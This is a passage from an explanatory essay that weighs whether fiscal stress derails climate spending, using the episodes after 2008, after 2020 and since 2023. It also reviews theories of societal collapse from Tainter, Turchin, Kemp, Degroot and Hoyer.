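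Trust and colleagues say derailment is likely as warming rises from 1.5°C toward 2°C, but they do not measure it. They propose faster adaptation as a safeguard. This seems right however likely derailment is, since less frequent flooding in a town leaves its government more time and money for other work.

### Climate spending when money is short

Part of the theory, that fiscal stress derails climate policy, can be tested against periods when governments were short of money. If it is correct, climate spending should have fallen after 2008, after 2020 and in the past two years.

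Government support for low-carbon energy rose after the 2008 financial crisis, then fell. The bank HSBC estimated that about 15 percent of the world's stimulus plans, more than $430 billion, went to low-carbon projects. When lenders lost confidence in southern European governments, those governments cut their support. Spain stopped subsidies for new renewable plants in January 2012. Greece taxed the income of existing solar farms and then cut their guaranteed prices, and new installations dropped from about 1,000 megawatts in 2013 to under 20 in 2014. Investment in renewable energy across Europe fell by 44 percent in 2013, though cheaper panels explain some of that drop.

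Austerity also hurt climate adaptation by weakening England's flood defenses. Britain's National Audit Office found that funding for flood protection in England fell by 10 percent after inflation between 2010–11 and 2014–15, excluding £270 million of emergency money that the government added after severe floods in the winter of 2013–14. The flood damage therefore brought back some of the funding, which is the damping reaction that Laybourn and colleagues could not rule out.

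The theory's prediction failed after 2020. Public debt jumped almost everywhere, yet the EU borrowed jointly for a recovery fund and reserved at least 37 percent of it for climate. In 2022 the United States passed clean energy tax credits that officials first expected to cost nearly $400 billion over ten years. Borrowing was extremely cheap when the EU made its decision, and lenders were not demanding cuts. High debt evidently doesn't stop climate spending unless lenders or the government's own budget rules force the government to choose what to cut.

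Since then, governments have cut some climate programs and funded others. Germany's constitutional court removed €60 billion from a climate fund in 2023 because the government had broken limits on borrowing. In 2025 parliament loosened the limits and promised the same fund €100 billion. France stopped taking applications for home renovation grants in January 2026 because its divided parliament had not passed a budget. Britain is closing an insulation program that households paid for through their energy bills, while spending about £15 billion of public money on home upgrades.

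The largest cut has little to do with saving money. In July 2025 the United States ended many of its clean energy credits, which was expected to save about $500 billion over ten years, but the same law increased deficits by $3.4 trillion. The federal government also redirected $365 million meant for rooftop solar in Puerto Rico to repairs of the failing grid. This looks like a small case of derailment, in which an emergency uses up the money for a longer-term solution, but the administration opposed solar subsidies anyway.

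A banking crisis caused the shortage of money in 2008, and a pandemic caused it in 2020. Climate damage was not the cause in any of these periods. The evidence therefore supports only the second half of Harris's loop, in which fiscal stress weakens climate policy, and only where a government had lost its lenders' trust or restricted its own ability to borrow or spend. Nobody has yet observed the whole loop in a wealthy state.

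### Older collapses

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter offered the best-known general explanation of collapse. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and laws. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a state spends nearly everything on maintaining what it already has, leaving no reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion. Rome's emperors paid for their armies by cutting the silver content of their coins from nearly 100 percent under Augustus to less than 5 percent by about 270, though the western empire lasted another two centuries.

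Lawrence and colleagues cite research on organizations suggesting that an overloaded hierarchy may break into smaller units or reorganize so that its parts run themselves, instead of collapsing. Tainter also doubted that a single modern state could collapse as earlier societies had. He thought its neighbors would absorb it, a larger power or an international lender would pay to keep it going, or its own citizens would bear the cost. The Greek crisis, more than 20 years later, combined the last two outcomes. Tainter added that the next true collapse would have to be global, because only a global collapse would leave nobody to help.

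Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, puts public debt closer to the center. In a formula that builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work, he measures political stress as a product:

stress = popular hardship × rivalry within the elite × weakness of the state

State weakness is itself calculated as the debt ratio multiplied by public distrust. Because the terms are multiplied, doubling all three terms raises stress eightfold, while a state that people trust can safely owe a great deal. Japan fits this well, as does France in 1789, when a bankrupt king had to call an assembly full of ambitious and angry men. Turchin's 2010 prediction that instability in the United States would peak around 2020 was good, but it was only one forecast, and researchers have much freedom in choosing how to measure "rivalry". If the theory is right, emigration may have calmed Greece,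 since many of the people most likely to compete for scarce posts at home took jobs in Germany or Britain.

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on several hundred states and empires over 5,000 years. Kemp argues that rulers and the rich took more and more from everyone else until few people wished to defend the state and a drought, plague or war could bring it down. He also reports that many ordinary people did better afterwards. Skeletons from after Rome's fall, for example, are often taller. But these skeletons are poor evidence that the fall itself was painless, because they belong to survivors and their descendants, who had more land each because there were fewer people. Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to be so mild, because few people can now produce their own food and some states have nuclear weapons.

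Writers on collapse naturally study societies that collapsed, so they can miss those that withstood similar shocks. Dagomar Degroot and colleagues (2021) instead started with two cold periods, in the sixth century and from the thirteenth to the nineteenth, and found many societies that adapted through trade, new crops, better institutions or migration. The Dutch Republic grew rich during some of the coldest decades, partly by shipping grain from the Baltic to hungrier places. By contrast, Finland lost perhaps a quarter to a third of its people to famine in 1696 and 1697. Daniel Hoyer and colleagues (2023), who compared more than 150 past crises, also found that similar shocks led to collapse in some places and reform in others.

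In most of those societies most people farmed, so a bad harvest cut the food supply and tax receipts in the same year. Farming is now 1 or 2 percent of GDP in most wealthy countries, which can buy food abroad and borrow to pay for it. They depend instead on electricity, payment systems and supply chains that Rome never had, and the old cases provide no evidence about these. The successes are also unreliable guides. The Dutch adapted to a long cold period that lowered average temperatures in the northern hemisphere by about half a degree, perhaps a fifth of the change now expected by 2100.
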